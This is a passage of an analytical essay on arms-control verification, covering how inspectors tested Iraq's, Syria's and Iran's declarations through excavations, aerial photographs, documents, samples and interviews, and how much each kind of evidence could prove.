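Al-Sahaf and colleagues described another excavation, of missile engines. The number of engine parts matched the declaration, but UNSCOM asked whether they came from operational missiles or from training missiles and Iraqi copies. The two sides argued for about two months over which country's laboratories should analyze the metal. According to the delegation, the results supported Iraq, and UNSCOM then moved on to the warheads and the propellant.

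Inspectors learned less from digging for the parts for missiles that Iraq had tried to build itself. Iraq said it had blown up and buried parts at Al Alam, near Tikrit, but inspectors could account for only 12 of an estimated 100 tonnes. Iraq then said it had dug up many of the parts in 1992 and melted them. Inspectors looked for the ingots from this and other melting operations and could verify 50 of an estimated 200 tonnes. Iraq next said it had thrown some material into rivers and canals. Each new explanation was physically possible but harder to check than the previous one.

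Inspectors had a clearer test in the R-400, an Iraqi aerial bomb that held 90 litres of chemical or biological agent. Iraq first declared 1,200 of these bombs and later 1,550. It said it had filled 157 with biological agents and destroyed them at the Al Azzizziyah firing range in 1991. Amir al-Saadi, an adviser to Saddam Hussein, told UNSCOM that the inventory of the bombs' contents and serial numbers had also been destroyed.

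In 1997 UNSCOM found three intact bombs at the range and fragments of about 20 more, then stopped because of unexploded munitions. Iraq resumed the work in February 2003. By 3 March it had recovered another eight complete bombs, 94 base plates and more than 250 fragments. If each base plate came from a different bomb and nobody counted a bomb twice, the two excavations had found about 125 of the 157 bombs. The remaining 32 could have held nearly 2,900 litres of agent.

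UNMOVIC was cautious about this result. The base plates of chemical and biological R-400s looked the same, and tests could not confirm what the newly recovered bombs had contained. Some fragments did have the black stripe or epoxy coating used for biological bombs. A photograph showed biological R-400s at an air base in October 1991, months after Iraq said it had destroyed them all. One bomb that should have contained aflatoxin, a poison made by mould, tested positive for botulinum toxin instead. UNMOVIC thought the digging was unlikely to settle the question, and could not rule out that some filled bombs remained.

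That was a fair statement of what the inspectors could prove. But the new excavation had raised the number of bombs recovered at the place where Iraq said it had destroyed them from roughly 25 to well over 100. Iraq could not easily have arranged this if most of the bombs were still hidden. It could have planted parts, as it had with the warheads, but planting 94 base plates and eight complete bombs would have been much harder with inspectors watching.

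### What the aerial photographs showed

UNSCOM could also compare Iraq's dates with aerial photographs. Iraq produced a document to support its claim that 15 special warheads had reached Nibai at 10 p.m. on 8 July 1991, and said it had destroyed them the next day. A photograph from 9 July showed no warheads there and no sign of destruction. Iraq also said it had destroyed missile launchers at Bismayah in July. When photographs contradicted this, it changed the date to October. Butler told the Council that Iraq had coached its witnesses for six years to support the false date.

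The photographs proved that parts of Iraq's account were wrong, but could not show whether the weapons still existed. An official might have given the wrong date to hide a delay, to protect someone, or because he had forgotten. UNSCOM and later UNMOVIC nevertheless drew further inferences from the timing. If Iraq had not destroyed all 15 warheads together as it said, it had kept some of them for a while. If it had kept warheads, it might also have kept missiles to carry them and propellant for the missiles. The evidence supported only the first of these inferences, though the others were possible.

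Iraq had declared ten lorry-loads of missile parts at Al Alam, but the photographs showed more than 100 vehicles there in early July 1991. The inspectors searched government and security offices around Tikrit and found no papers about a movement on that scale. But they learned that convoys run by the Special Security Organization, which protected Saddam Hussein and his government, could pass through checkpoints without documents. UNSCOM took this as a sign that Iraq might have diverted material. It was also evidence that Iraq could carry out a large secret operation without leaving written records, as it had claimed.

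### Papers that Iraq said it did not have

Hussein Kamel left Iraq on 8 August 1995. Iraqi officials then led UNSCOM's chairman to Kamel's poultry farm near Baghdad, where about 150 boxes held research papers, plans, photographs and videotapes from the weapons programmes. The officials said Kamel had hidden the material without the government's knowledge.

UNSCOM doubted that Kamel had acted alone and that the boxes held everything. Aerial photographs showed about ten shipping containers at the farm on 26 July. On 9 August the containers were gone, lorries were coming and going, and boxes stood in stacks. By 19 August, a day before the inspectors arrived, the lorries had left. Iraq said the containers were for the potato harvest, but photographs from other years showed no containers there. The farm's manager said the Special Security Organization had arrested him on 9 August. Iraq denied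 this and said another security service had found the papers that day and forgotten to report them until 18 August.

Inspectors also found no assembly drawings for the Scud missile in the boxes, no detailed recipes for chemical agents and no meaningful documents on how Iraq had put biological agents into weapons. Butler conceded that he had no strong evidence that officials had sorted the papers and kept some back. But Iraq would probably have had documents on these subjects, so their absence was a better reason for suspicion than the number of boxes.

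A paper that inspectors found in March 1998 was more damaging to Iraq's account. Iraq had said that its missile factories collected all their documents by September 1991 and gave them to Kamel's representatives for destruction by October. But the paper described a meeting at a launcher factory on 20 February 1993, at which the factory agreed to move some documents to "alternative sites", destroy others and keep its commercial papers. UNSCOM so had good reason to think that Iraq had hidden records in 1993, but it didn't know whether those records still existed in 1998 or whether they concerned any surviving weapons.

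In November 1998 UNSCOM asked for 12 specific sets of documents. Iraq's answers, and UNSCOM's reasons for doubting them, included these:

| Record | Iraq's answer | UNSCOM's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Production of the nerve agent VX in 1990 | Never existed, because the attempt failed | Iraqi staff had confirmed in interviews that there were records |
| Brigadier Ismail's diary, with notes on missile warheads | He destroyed it with other personal papers | He did not say so when inspectors first asked for it again |
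| A missile commander's report of January 1991 | He took notes for his memoirs, then destroyed it | His superiors should have had the original |
| An inventory of weapons from May 1991 | Nobody made one | Several sources had told UNSCOM that one existed |
| Orders to destroy the weapons | Tariq Aziz gave them orally | The units involved would have needed written orders |
| The inquiry into Kamel's defection | There was no official inquiry | Iraq had often said there was one |

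Some of the objections were stronger than others. The commander's report had a recipient, so asking for the recipient's copy was an obvious next step. The demand for written orders was weaker because it rested mainly on the assumption that the government would have put the order in writing, which a government hiding an operation from inspectors might well have avoided.

Iraq's answer about VX was partly convincing. It had given UNSCOM the annual production report and the year-end inventory for 1990, and neither mentioned VX, which is consistent with a failed attempt to produce it. But Al-Sahaf and colleagues had described two failed batches totalling 1.5 tonnes, and chemists working at that scale would normally have kept notes on what went wrong. A search for laboratory notebooks would have been a better test than another request for production records.

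The inspectors were partly to blame for the loss of the diary. According to Iraq, it had shown them the whole diary in 1996, and the chief inspector had copied a few relevant pages and returned the rest. More than a year later UNSCOM wanted all of it. UNSCOM could have avoided the dispute by copying every page in 1996. In another case, involving a letter about the development of chemical weapons, Iraq acknowledged in 1996 that the letter had existed and promised to look for it. The next year Iraq said that it could not find the letter and that the letter therefore no longer existed, although a failed search does not show that a document is gone.

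When Iraq finally handed over the Air Force document, UNMOVIC read it as showing that Iraq had used 6,526 fewer chemical bombs in its war with Iran than it had declared. Hans Blix, who led UNMOVIC, told the Security Council on 27 January 2003 that those bombs would have held about 1,000 tonnes of chemical agent. He said that without evidence to the contrary, the inspectors had to assume that these quantities were unaccounted for.

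"Unaccounted for" meant that two Iraqi figures disagreed. If the document was right, thousands more bombs had survived the war than Iraq admitted, but if it was incomplete, there might be no missing bombs. Iraq said it was incomplete because it left out three air bases, whose records were lost when the bases were occupied in 1991.

Whether that explanation works depends on when the document was compiled. In 1998 Iraq described it as notes that a non-commissioned officer had handwritten in the 1980s for his own use, but in 2003 Iraq said an officer had compiled it in 1995. The records lost in 1991 would have been unavailable to someone writing in 1995, but not to someone writing in the 1980s, during the war with Iran. UNMOVIC asked for the officer's name and whereabouts. Inspectors could also have checked whether the three bases were missing from the document, and tested the age of the paper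 and ink as they had in South Africa.

Finding more documents could even make Iraq's position worse. Iraq had accounted for about 12,900 artillery shells filled with mustard gas. In December 1995 it found papers showing that it had owned 13,500 before the 1991 war, and giving these papers to UNSCOM left some 550 shells unaccounted for. Iraq suggested that bombing had destroyed them. UNSCOM took the gap seriously because shells recovered in 1997 and 1998 still contained mustard that was 94 to 97% pure, according to its final report, forwarded by Türk and van Walsum (1999) in *Letter dated 27 January 1999 from the Permanent Representatives*.

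On 16 January 2003 inspectors found some 3,000 pages of documents in the home of an Iraqi scientist, many of them about using lasers to enrich uranium. Iraq said researchers sometimes took work home. Blix told the Council that the inspectors suspected a deliberate policy of hiding papers in private houses. A month later Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the IAEA, reported that the papers seemed to be the scientist's personal files and did not change the agency's conclusions about the laser programme. The discovery was not evidence of a current weapons programme, but it showed that an official search of government archives could miss thousands of relevant pages.

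### Witnesses and suppliers

Interviews produced conflicting numbers. Just after Kamel's defection, the general who had run Iraq's main missile plant mentioned an order for 75 containers for special warheads and a later order for 25 more, 100 in total. A month later al-Saadi put the total at 75, and in 1997 he said the higher figure had been a mistake. Without production records, inspectors could not tell whether the first general had accidentally revealed the true number or misremembered it.

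Inspectors also doubted that Iraq had named everyone they needed to interview. Iraq listed fewer than 132 experts and technicians from its entire chemical weapons programme, while UNMOVIC's own database had more than 325 people in research or responsible production jobs at one plant. Leaving names off a list can conceal evidence as effectively as withholding files, but inspectors could check this list against names they already had.

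Suppliers' records were most useful for investigating biological weapons. UNSCOM knew that Iraq had imported yeast extract, a nutrient for growing bacteria, and left it out of its declaration. The omitted extract was enough to grow three to four times as much anthrax as Iraq had admitted making. Iraq replied that UNSCOM had confused these purchases with orders for a forensic laboratory, but the purchase records were strong evidence that the declaration was incomplete.

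UNSCOM asked Iraq's main suppliers of artillery shells and rockets for their sales records but did not get them. Even full records would have been hard to interpret, because Iraq had bought similar munitions for ordinary use from the same companies. UNMOVIC later counted almost 500 missile-related imports for which Iraq had not properly identified the supplier, often writing only "local market". Iraq was under a trade embargo, so it had a reason to protect its foreign sellers whatever it was buying.

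### How UNMOVIC treated the gaps in 2003

UNMOVIC's working paper of 6 March 2003 sorted about 100 unresolved issues into 29 groups. For each group, it described the evidence, gave UNMOVIC's assessment and listed actions Iraq could take. The Security Council had required the remaining tasks to be "clearly defined and precise", which UNMOVIC understood as protecting Iraq from inspectors who kept raising new demands. The paper was an improvement on the approach of UNSCOM, which had refused to provide a finite list.

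The paper did not treat every missing document as proof that Iraq had a weapon. UNMOVIC often asked for "credible evidence, documentary or other", and thought continued monitoring might sometimes make up for an unanswerable question. It also accepted that some items would never be fully accounted for. Inspectors had hoped to work out the number of missile warheads from the metal rings inside them, but by 2003 Iraq had used about half of its several thousand partly finished rings in a newer missile, so an accurate count was no longer possible.

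But many of the listed actions depended on documents that Iraq had already said it didn't have. UNMOVIC again asked for Brigadier Ismail's full diary and the minutes of the 1991 committee. It did not explain what Iraq could do instead if the diary no longer existed. UNMOVIC usually concluded that it could not rule out surviving weapons, which was accurate but would have been equally accurate if Iraq had destroyed all of them and lost the proof.

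Blix told the Council on 14 February that it should not jump to the conclusion that unaccounted-for weapons existed, although the possibility remained. On 7 March he argued that Iraq had a "highly developed administrative system" and should be able to provide more documents. This was a reasonable ground for pressing Iraq, which kept a great many records and had repeatedly produced papers after denying that it had them. The argument was weaker as evidence about the secret destruction, because officials in a well-run administration can still be told to write nothing down.

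UNMOVIC had also seen flaws in Iraq's record-keeping. In January 2003 inspectors found 12 empty chemical rocket warheads in a storehouse southwest of Baghdad, and a few more turned up elsewhere. Iraq said it had overlooked the 12 since 1991. UNMOVIC observed that Iraq might not have a complete and accurate inventory of these weapons. If so, some of the gaps resulted from bad accounting, and Iraq's leaders could not have filled them even if they had wanted to.

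The searches supported Iraq's denial that it had resumed making weapons of mass destruction. Inspectors had found no evidence of chemical or biological weapons activity since 1998, and no underground facility of special interest, despite many intelligence reports. They did find missiles that exceeded the permitted range, which Iraq began destroying on 1 March. These results couldn't prove that nothing remained in a country of Iraq's size. But inspectors who repeatedly search where informants send them and find nothing should gradually lower their estimate of what is hidden.

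### What turned up after the invasion

The Iraq Survey Group could search occupied Iraq without the government's permission, read captured files and question officials in custody. In its 2004 report, the group concluded that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991, and found no credible sign that it had made more. It also found no evidence that Iraq had kept any Scud missiles. The group judged that Iraq had apparently destroyed its hidden biological weapons in 1991 and 1992 and had probably destroyed the remaining bulk agent, but could not fully document this. Even with this access, the group could not resolve every question, partly because looters and fires had destroyed many records in 2003.

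Iraq had hidden some records, including papers on its 819 imported Scuds that would have supported its claim that none were left. Mahdi Obeidi, an Iraqi nuclear scientist, buried documents and parts for uranium centrifuges in his garden in 1991 and handed them to the Americans in 2003. Blix's suspicion about private homes was right in at least one important case. Iraq could have used what Obeidi buried to restart a programme, but it was not a working programme. The inspectors were right that Iraq was hiding documents, but some people wrongly concluded that it must also be hiding a large arsenal.

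No one found 6,500 bombs filled with chemical agent either. The *New York Times* reported in 2014 that American troops had found about 5,000 chemical munitions between 2004 and 2011, all made before 1991. Many were corroded, but some still contained agent that injured soldiers. Iraq was therefore wrong to say it had no prohibited weapons at all. But these scattered leftovers were not the usable stockpile that other governments had described, and they look more like the overlooked rocket warheads found in January 2003.

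In hindsight, the excavations were among the best tests. They pointed towards destruction even though Iraq had lied about dates and moved evidence. Photographs and purchase records were useful for exposing false declarations and had helped force Iraq to admit real programmes. But they became misleading when people treated every false statement about the past as a sign that Iraq still had weapons.

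### Why Iraq could not prove that it had stopped

In *Cheater's Dilemma* (2020), the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer uses the title phrase to describe Iraq's position. A state that has broken the rules and then stopped has to decide how much to admit. Disclosing an old violation confirms that its earlier declarations were false and gives its opponents a reason to keep punishing it. If it stays silent, inspectors may discover the violation anyway and then believe it even less.

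Iraq kept its biological programme secret until inspectors had overwhelming evidence, and its admission in July 1995 still left out the weapons. It admitted the weapons and handed over the papers from the farm after Kamel's defection. UNSCOM responded by investigating concealment more aggressively. Butler concluded that Iraq had always been able to produce new information under pressure. That was true of the past, but inspectors cannot use it to decide when to stop, because a state with nothing left to disclose responds to pressure in the same way as one that is still withholding information.

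Braut-Hegghammer also found that Iraq's leaders disagreed about how much to reveal and had trouble getting their subordinates to cooperate. Her account differs from the common view that Saddam Hussein deliberately kept others guessing to deter Iran. The Iraq Survey Group had given that motive considerable weight, and thought he never resolved the conflict between getting sanctions lifted and appearing strong. Both explanations may be partly right, and under either one, an official's obstruction was poor evidence of a hidden weapon, since he might have been following a policy of bluff or protecting himself.

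In *Saddam versus the Inspectors* (2018), Gregory Koblentz, who studies biological weapons and arms control, gives another reason for Iraq's obstruction. The organisations that had hidden Iraq's weapons and papers also protected Saddam from coups and assassination. Inspectors investigating the concealment methods therefore had to ask about his guards, their movements and their communications. Saddam had a security reason to refuse, unrelated to chemical bombs, but when Iraq blocked the inspectors, they understandably saw this as more concealment.

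The same fear affected the much lower-ranking scientists who destroyed bulk biological agent in 1991 by pouring anthrax onto the ground near one of Saddam's palaces. They kept the location secret until 2004 because they were afraid he would find out. UN inspectors could have tested the soil if they had known where to look, but those who knew feared their own government more than the inspectors.

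## Syria and Iran: archives that came to light after years of denial

Iraq had mostly told the truth about destroying its weapons, although inspectors could not confirm it. Bashar al-Assad's government in Syria gave similar answers about missing chemicals, but after it fell in December 2024, inspectors found chemical munitions that it had never declared. Specialists are still working through Syria's papers. Iran had denied for years that it had worked on nuclear weapons when Israeli agents stole an archive that appears to describe that work. Iran says the archive is a forgery.

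### What Assad's government told inspectors

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after rockets filled with the nerve agent sarin killed more than a thousand people in Ghouta, near Damascus. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, according to Arab News' *Syria says it has handed over 100,000 documents to chemical weapons watchdog*, and an international operation destroyed them. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which checks compliance with the convention, then had to find out whether Syria had declared everything.

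One of the hardest questions concerned mustard gas. Syria declared about 20 tonnes and said it had already destroyed much larger quantities, but it gave inspectors no documents to support this. That was not necessarily a claim that no records existed, because Syria may have been withholding them. In 2022 and 2023, the OPCW's monthly reports mentioned a list of declarations and documents that inspectors had been requesting since 2019. The OPCW needed Syria to say whether those papers existed.

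The gap was serious because so much of the material balance depended on it. Suppose a state made 300 tonnes of mustard gas, still has 20 and says it destroyed 280. If 10% of that destruction never happened, the state is hiding 28 tonnes, more than its declared stock. Inspectors can't count destroyed liquid as they counted bomb parts in Iraq. Mustard gas breaks down in water into thiodiglycol, so soil from a disposal pit might show that someone had dumped mustard gas there, but not whether it was 30 tonnes or 280.

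Syria also said that its scientists had used up tonnes of chemicals in research. Inspectors can check whether that is plausible by estimating how much work it would have involved. If an experiment takes 100 grams, a tonne is enough for 10,000 experiments, or about four years' work at ten each working day. A laboratory that busy would have needed many staff and produced a lot of waste and notebooks. But if "research" included filling test shells with five kilograms each, a tonne would fill only 200 shells. Inspectors therefore need to know what kind of research it was before they can judge the quantity.

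Sampling was better at testing Syria's claims about particular buildings. In 2015 Reuters reported that inspectors had found traces of sarin and VX at a military research site where Syria had declared neither. Syria had also declared that one production plant was never used, but in 2021 the OPCW concluded from samples and other information that workers had made nerve agents there or loaded them into weapons. Traces can disprove a claim that a building was never used, but they can't show how much it produced.

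Syria also changed its account. In 2014 it declared four facilities it had left out the year before, and it later amended its declaration several more times. The OPCW's Director-General, Ahmet Üzümcü, reported in July 2016 that his staff could not resolve all the gaps, and that many of Syria's explanations were not scientifically or technically plausible. Syria tended to make corrections after inspectors had found something, so the corrections were weak evidence of growing honesty.

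Samples from attacks provided another test of Syria's declaration. After a sarin attack on the town of Khan Sheikhoun in 2017, investigators from the OPCW and the United Nations compared the sarin with a precursor (a chemical used to make it) that Syria had surrendered. They found the same unusual impurities in both and concluded that the sarin had very likely been made with precursor from Syria's original stockpile. If so, either the international operation had missed some of that stockpile, or Syria had turned some of it into sarin earlier and kept the sarin. Either would contradict the declaration, but the samples don't show how much was missing from it.

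Some of Syria's answers would have been easy to support if they were true. Reuters reported in 2017 that Syria could not account for at least 2,000 aerial bombs designed to carry chemicals. The government said it had converted them to conventional weapons and then used or destroyed them. Converting that many bombs takes workshops, explosives and new markings, so inspectors could have asked for supply records and questioned the mechanics.

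By November 2020 the OPCW had published 86 monthly reports on Syria, and questions remained after more than 20 meetings with Syrian officials, according to Al-Bab's *'Outstanding issues' fuel suspicion that Syria is hiding chemical weapons* (2020). Inspectors raised 26 issues and resolved seven. The OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) still listed the other 19 as open in May 2026. They involved large quantities of agents and munitions that Syria might not have declared or that inspectors had not verified.

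### What inspectors found after Assad fell

The new government let inspectors back in from March 2025. Syria had originally declared 26 locations, but the OPCW now had information about more than 100 others. Inspectors began to visit them, interview former weapons scientists and collect documents.

| Date | Papers |
|---|---|
| By February 2026 | More than 6,000 documents that inspectors had collected at the sites |
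| 15 January 2026 | 34 sealed boxes from the government |
| 4 March 2026 | Three more boxes, with over 7,500 pages |
| May 2026 | Thousands of pages at undeclared sites, where inspectors also found munitions |

These papers do not yet show whether Assad's government told the truth about the mustard gas. In February the OPCW said it could judge the relevance of the 34 boxes only after translating and analyzing their contents, and in May it promised to report the results later. The papers could include a production ledger that proves the declaration false or an order to destroy mustard gas that supports it, or they may be mostly leave forms and electricity bills. For now they show only that many papers survived at or near the sites, which would contradict a claim that the programme left no written trace, but not a claim that nobody recorded one particular disposal.

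The OPCW scanned the boxed papers and returned the originals to the Syrian authorities. Scans are enough for reading and searching, but inspectors would need the originals to test the age of paper and ink, as they did in South Africa. If inspectors find an important page, they should ask Syria to keep the original.

Nobody outside the OPCW can tell how large the collection is either. In October the foreign minister, Asaad al-Shaibani, said that Syria had submitted more than 100,000 official documents. In November the emergencies minister, Raed al-Saleh, told the convention's members that it had provided more than 100,000 pages, according to *الصالح*, a report by Syria's state news agency, SANA. One document may have dozens of pages, so the two figures could mean very different amounts of material. A verifier should make its own list of what it received.

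The weapons were much clearer evidence than the papers. In May 2026 inspectors found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets at several undeclared sites in central Syria and near the coast. Some of the rockets were of the type used at Ghouta (UN News, *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria*, 2026). In September an American envoy told the Security Council that the munitions awaiting destruction included empty M4000 bombs and Volcano rockets, types linked to the attacks on Khan Sheikhoun and Ghouta (News, *Syria announces 1st chemical materials destruction since fall of Assad regime*, 2026).

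Empty munitions prove that Assad's government left weapons out of its declaration, but they can't account for any missing mustard gas. Inspectors also took samples from decayed, buried barrels. Laboratories found one chemical warfare agent in the first samples and a second in later ones. The OPCW did not name the agents in its public reports or estimate how much the barrels had held.

In June the new government amended the declaration to add a production facility, two storage facilities and munitions. Europa Press' *La ONU anuncia que Siria ha empezado a destruir armas químicas* (2026) also mentions a precursor for nerve agents. Inspectors found the new inventories accurate, and in August they verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs. Interviews with former weapons scientists also supported the conclusion that Assad's government had not declared the whole programme, according to the OPCW's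 *Progress in the Implementation of Decision C-SS-4/DEC.3* (2026).

Inspectors still have much work to do. By May they had visited more than 20 locations and thought Syria might have to declare at least four of them, though they still had to establish what had happened there. At the same rate, 100 locations would include about 20 such places, but the true number may be lower because inspectors probably went first to the places where they expected to find something. In early November another team identified what was probably equipment for making or using chemical weapons, according to SANA's *منظمة حظر الأسلحة الكيميائية تشيد بتعاون سوريا في تدمير أسلحة*.

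Assad's government failed to report chemical weapons, and according to UN News' *Security Council LIVE* (2026), the IAEA found that it had also failed to report nuclear material.

Al-Shaibani has also made a no-records claim, saying in October that Assad's government had hidden or destroyed some of the records. This is believable, but he was describing what other people did before he took office, and blaming them is convenient. Inspectors should ask which archive is missing, who last had it, and how the new government knows it was destroyed. Syria has 18 suspects in custody over chemical attacks, including senior officers, and some of them may know, though defendants have an obvious reason to say that incriminating papers never existed.

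### Seventy-five missing cylinders

Evidence can disappear even when a government is cooperating. In August 2025, former Syrian experts told the OPCW about 75 undeclared cylinders at a site near Aleppo. Assad's air force had used such cylinders as weapons. OPCW investigators concluded, for example, that an air force helicopter had dropped at least one cylinder of chlorine on the town of Kafr Zeita in 2016.

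Inspectors reached the Aleppo site in late January 2026, after a delay caused partly by security concerns. The cylinders were gone. More than a dozen large precursor containers were still there but had been emptied. Syrian officials at first said they did not know where the cylinders were. On 28 January they said the cylinders had been removed on 24 December and reportedly destroyed by a local scrapyard. Inspectors visited the scrapyard the next day and saw pieces that "may have been part of gas cylinders". The Syrian army opened an investigation, and in May the OPCW was still waiting for its findings.

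The timing of the removal looks suspicious, because the OPCW had written to the Syrian authorities two weeks earlier, on 10 December, about preserving evidence at declared and suspected sites. But the message may never have reached the soldiers at the site, and scrap metal is valuable in a poor country after a long war. Inspectors could test the scrapyard story by looking for a receipt, weighing the pieces, counting valves and questioning the driver. Those tests might confirm what happened to the metal, but not what had been in the cylinders. The eight samples inspectors took from the emptied containers may be more useful.

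Assad's government had also reported a loss, saying in July 2021 that an air strike had destroyed two chlorine cylinders linked to a 2018 attack on the town of Douma. Inspectors had last seen them about 60 kilometres from the site of the strike and had told Syria not to move them. The new government behaved better by taking inspectors to the scrapyard and promising to report what its investigation found. It would be unfair to assume that it lied just because its predecessor did. But the cylinders are gone despite its good intentions, and the OPCW could have asked for photographs and serial numbers as soon as it heard about them in August.

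### Russia's criticism of the OPCW

Russia, Assad's longtime ally, blames the inspectors. Its UN ambassador, Vasily Nebenzya, told the Security Council in September 2026 that the OPCW had dragged out the dispute for more than a decade and was now looking for "so-called concealed elements" in order to blame the former government. The National's *Syria begins destroying chemical weapon materials in break with Assad era* (2026) reported that he had "reasonable doubts" about the OPCW's findings and demanded clear, verifiable evidence. TASS's *Russia calls on OPCW to act professionally* reported that he also accused OPCW staff of refusing to correct their methods.

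Nebenzya has a point about evidence. The OPCW has not published the papers or named the agents in the barrels, so outsiders must trust its summaries. Syria's new leaders also want to see Assad's officials convicted, which gives them a motive to make the evidence look as incriminating as possible. But his complaint about methods does little to explain the bombs and rockets. Inspectors found them, Syria declared them, and inspectors then watched 42 bombs being destroyed. Anyone who thinks they were planted has to explain who made them and where.

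Assad's government contributed to the delay by giving implausible answers for years. The OPCW also withdrew its staff from Syria in March 2026 because of threats in the region, and Syria's UN ambassador, Ibrahim Olabi, said that Israeli attacks had at times completely halted destruction work (Arab News' *Syria destroys chemical weapons for first time since 2014*).

The OPCW also rewarded Syria's progress before all its questions were answered. In 2021 its members suspended some of Syria's rights, including its vote, until Syria had resolved all the outstanding issues and declared all its chemical weapons and related facilities. In November 2025 they allowed the Executive Council to restore those rights in view of "any progress made", and it did so on 9 July 2026. This arrangement, which Iraq never had, lets a cooperative government benefit from what it discloses, even if records it never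 controlled are permanently lost. Inspectors lose some leverage, but they can still investigate because Syria's obligations under the convention remain.

### What Iran told the IAEA

Iran mostly denied that the activity had taken place, rather than claiming that its records were missing. From 2005 the IAEA received documents from other governments that appeared to describe Iranian work on high explosives, a missile warhead and uranium conversion. In 2008 Iran answered with a 117-page assessment and said the documents were forged. It didn't dispute some of the facts in them, but said those facts concerned civilian work or conventional weapons.

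The IAEA could not treat accurate details as proof that a document was genuine, because a good forger includes real names and purchases to make the rest convincing. But once Iran had admitted that certain work took place, inspectors could ask for the records that an innocent project would have produced. If Iran really bought fast-acting detonators for the oil industry, for example, someone should have a contract and test results from a well.

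Iran gave further answers in 2015, as part of the deal that limited its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. It denied that it had ever had a coordinated weapons programme, and that the AMAD Plan named in the documents had existed. But in December 2015 the IAEA concluded that Iran had made a coordinated effort before the end of 2003, and that some activities continued afterwards. It judged that the work had not gone beyond feasibility studies, scientific studies and acquiring certain skills, and it had no credible indications of such work after 2009.

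Iran's answers about a building at the Parchin military complex were hard to check. The IAEA suspected that the building had held a chamber for explosive tests, while Iran said it had held chemicals for making explosives. Satellite images showed extensive construction and earth-moving at the site from February 2012, after the IAEA had asked to visit, and inspectors did not get samples until 2015. The samples contained two particles of uranium that seemed to have been chemically processed, too few to show that anyone had used nuclear material there. The IAEA said that its information did not support Iran's account and that Iran's work at the site had seriously undermined verification.

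The IAEA's board closed this part of its inquiry two weeks later to let the nuclear deal go ahead, even though Iran had not accepted the main finding.

### Testing a stolen archive

In January 2018 Israeli agents broke into a warehouse in southern Tehran and took part of an archive out of the country. On 30 April Benjamin Netanyahu, Israel's prime minister, announced that they had brought back 55,000 pages and another 55,000 files on 183 compact discs. The material included photographs, drawings and memos about the AMAD Plan, among them a plan for five nuclear warheads. Other memos discussed how to continue some of the work after Iran halted the programme in 2003. Iran said the archive was fabricated.

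If the archive is genuine, Iran kept detailed records of a programme that it told the IAEA had never existed. This does not mean that Iran was still building a bomb in 2018. Iraqi officials also hid weapons papers long after the work had stopped. A government may keep such papers because it wants to preserve knowledge or restart the work later, or because nobody dares to throw them away.

An archive supplied by a third state raises problems that a document found by inspectors doesn't. Israel opposed the nuclear deal and chose what to show, so it could have left out pages that helped Iran. It could also have mixed a few forgeries in with thousands of real documents. No neutral observer saw the papers leave the warehouse, and the researchers from Harvard's Belfer Center who examined the material in Israel in January 2019 saw only samples.

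A verifier should therefore ask for the whole collection and access to the originals, including the discs. It can test paper and ink, and check whether file dates and software versions fit and whether reference numbers and signatures are consistent across many files. The best check is to compare the collection with unpublished papers the verifier already holds, because a forger couldn't have copied details from them. But if the same intelligence service supplied both sets, agreement between them proves little.

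These tests apply to individual documents, so finding that one letter is genuine or forged doesn't establish whether the rest of the archive is authentic. The verifier should also look for passages that are awkward for the state that supplied the archive, because a forger working for that state would have little reason to write them.

The strongest test is to check a detail from the documents on site. If a memo describes uranium work in a particular building, inspectors can go there and take samples. The IAEA said in 2018 that it never takes information from other governments at face value and assesses it together with everything else it knows.

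### Uranium at the sites

Environmental sampling works because handling uranium scatters tiny particles that are hard to remove completely. Inspectors wipe surfaces or collect soil, and laboratories look for particles whose chemical form or mixture of isotopes doesn't occur in nature. The IAEA investigated four places:

| Place | What had happened before inspectors could sample | What they found |
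|---|---|---|
| Turquzabad | Iran removed containers in 2018 | Processed uranium, in samples from 2019 |
| Varamin | Iran demolished most of the buildings in 2004 | Processed uranium, in samples from 2020 |
| Marivan | Satellite images from July 2019 suggested a clean-up | Processed uranium, in samples from 2020 |
| Lavisan-Shian | Iran razed the site in 2003 and 2004 | No evidence of nuclear material, in samples from June 2004, though the razing had made it very hard to detect |

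Netanyahu had publicly named Turquzabad in September 2018. The IAEA has not published the source of each lead, so the samples can't authenticate the archive as a whole. They show that intelligence pointing to these places was worth checking.

Iran refused access to Varamin and Marivan for months in 2020, arguing that the IAEA could not base requests on fabricated intelligence. Iran could reasonably worry that a hostile government would invent a document to get inspectors into a military base and use them to spy. But a few soil samples reveal little about a base and could have helped clear Iran if the intelligence was false. Iran agreed to grant access that August, after the IAEA's board had called on it to cooperate.

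Iran later suggested that saboteurs might have planted the uranium. That is possible, since particles are small and easy to carry. But saboteurs would have needed access to three places and the right kind of uranium for each. They could also have left signs of planting, such as contamination only on the surface or only where inspectors were likely to walk. The IAEA did not accept Iran's explanations for Varamin and Turquzabad.

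The IAEA was more receptive about Marivan. Iran said the particles might have come from a mine that a foreign organisation once ran there, and in 2023 the IAEA accepted this as possible and had no further questions about them. It still believed that Iran had carried out explosive tests at Marivan in 2003, but it had to rely on other information because the particles were no longer useful evidence.

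In May 2025 the IAEA concluded that Iran had run an undeclared, structured nuclear programme until the early 2000s and had used undeclared nuclear material in some of it. It assessed that Varamin had been a pilot plant for processing uranium ore, and that Iran had kept nuclear material or heavily contaminated equipment at Turquzabad from 2009 to 2018. The IAEA does not know where those items went. Iran rejected the report and again attributed its findings to forged Israeli documents. In June the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations.

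The particles are good evidence that someone handled uranium at these places, and they make a complete fabrication much less likely. They can't show that senior officials approved five warheads. The case for that still depends on documents and how well they fit together.

### The missing camera memory at Karaj

The IAEA has also lost records from its own equipment. In February 2021 Iran stopped giving it recordings from some surveillance cameras, but agreed to let the cameras keep running and to store the data in Iran. In June an attack damaged a workshop at Karaj that made parts for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. Iran removed the IAEA's four cameras from the workshop and showed them to inspectors in September. The attack had destroyed one camera and badly damaged another. The destroyed camera's memory unit was missing.

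Iran blamed the attack for the loss of the footage. The IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, said in December that he found the disappearance strange. An explosion can destroy a memory unit, but it would usually leave fragments. Inspectors could look for them in the debris and examine the camera's housing to see whether the unit was inside during the explosion. Even if Iran removed the unit on purpose, that doesn't prove it was diverting centrifuge parts, because it may have wanted to keep the footage from anyone planning another attack.

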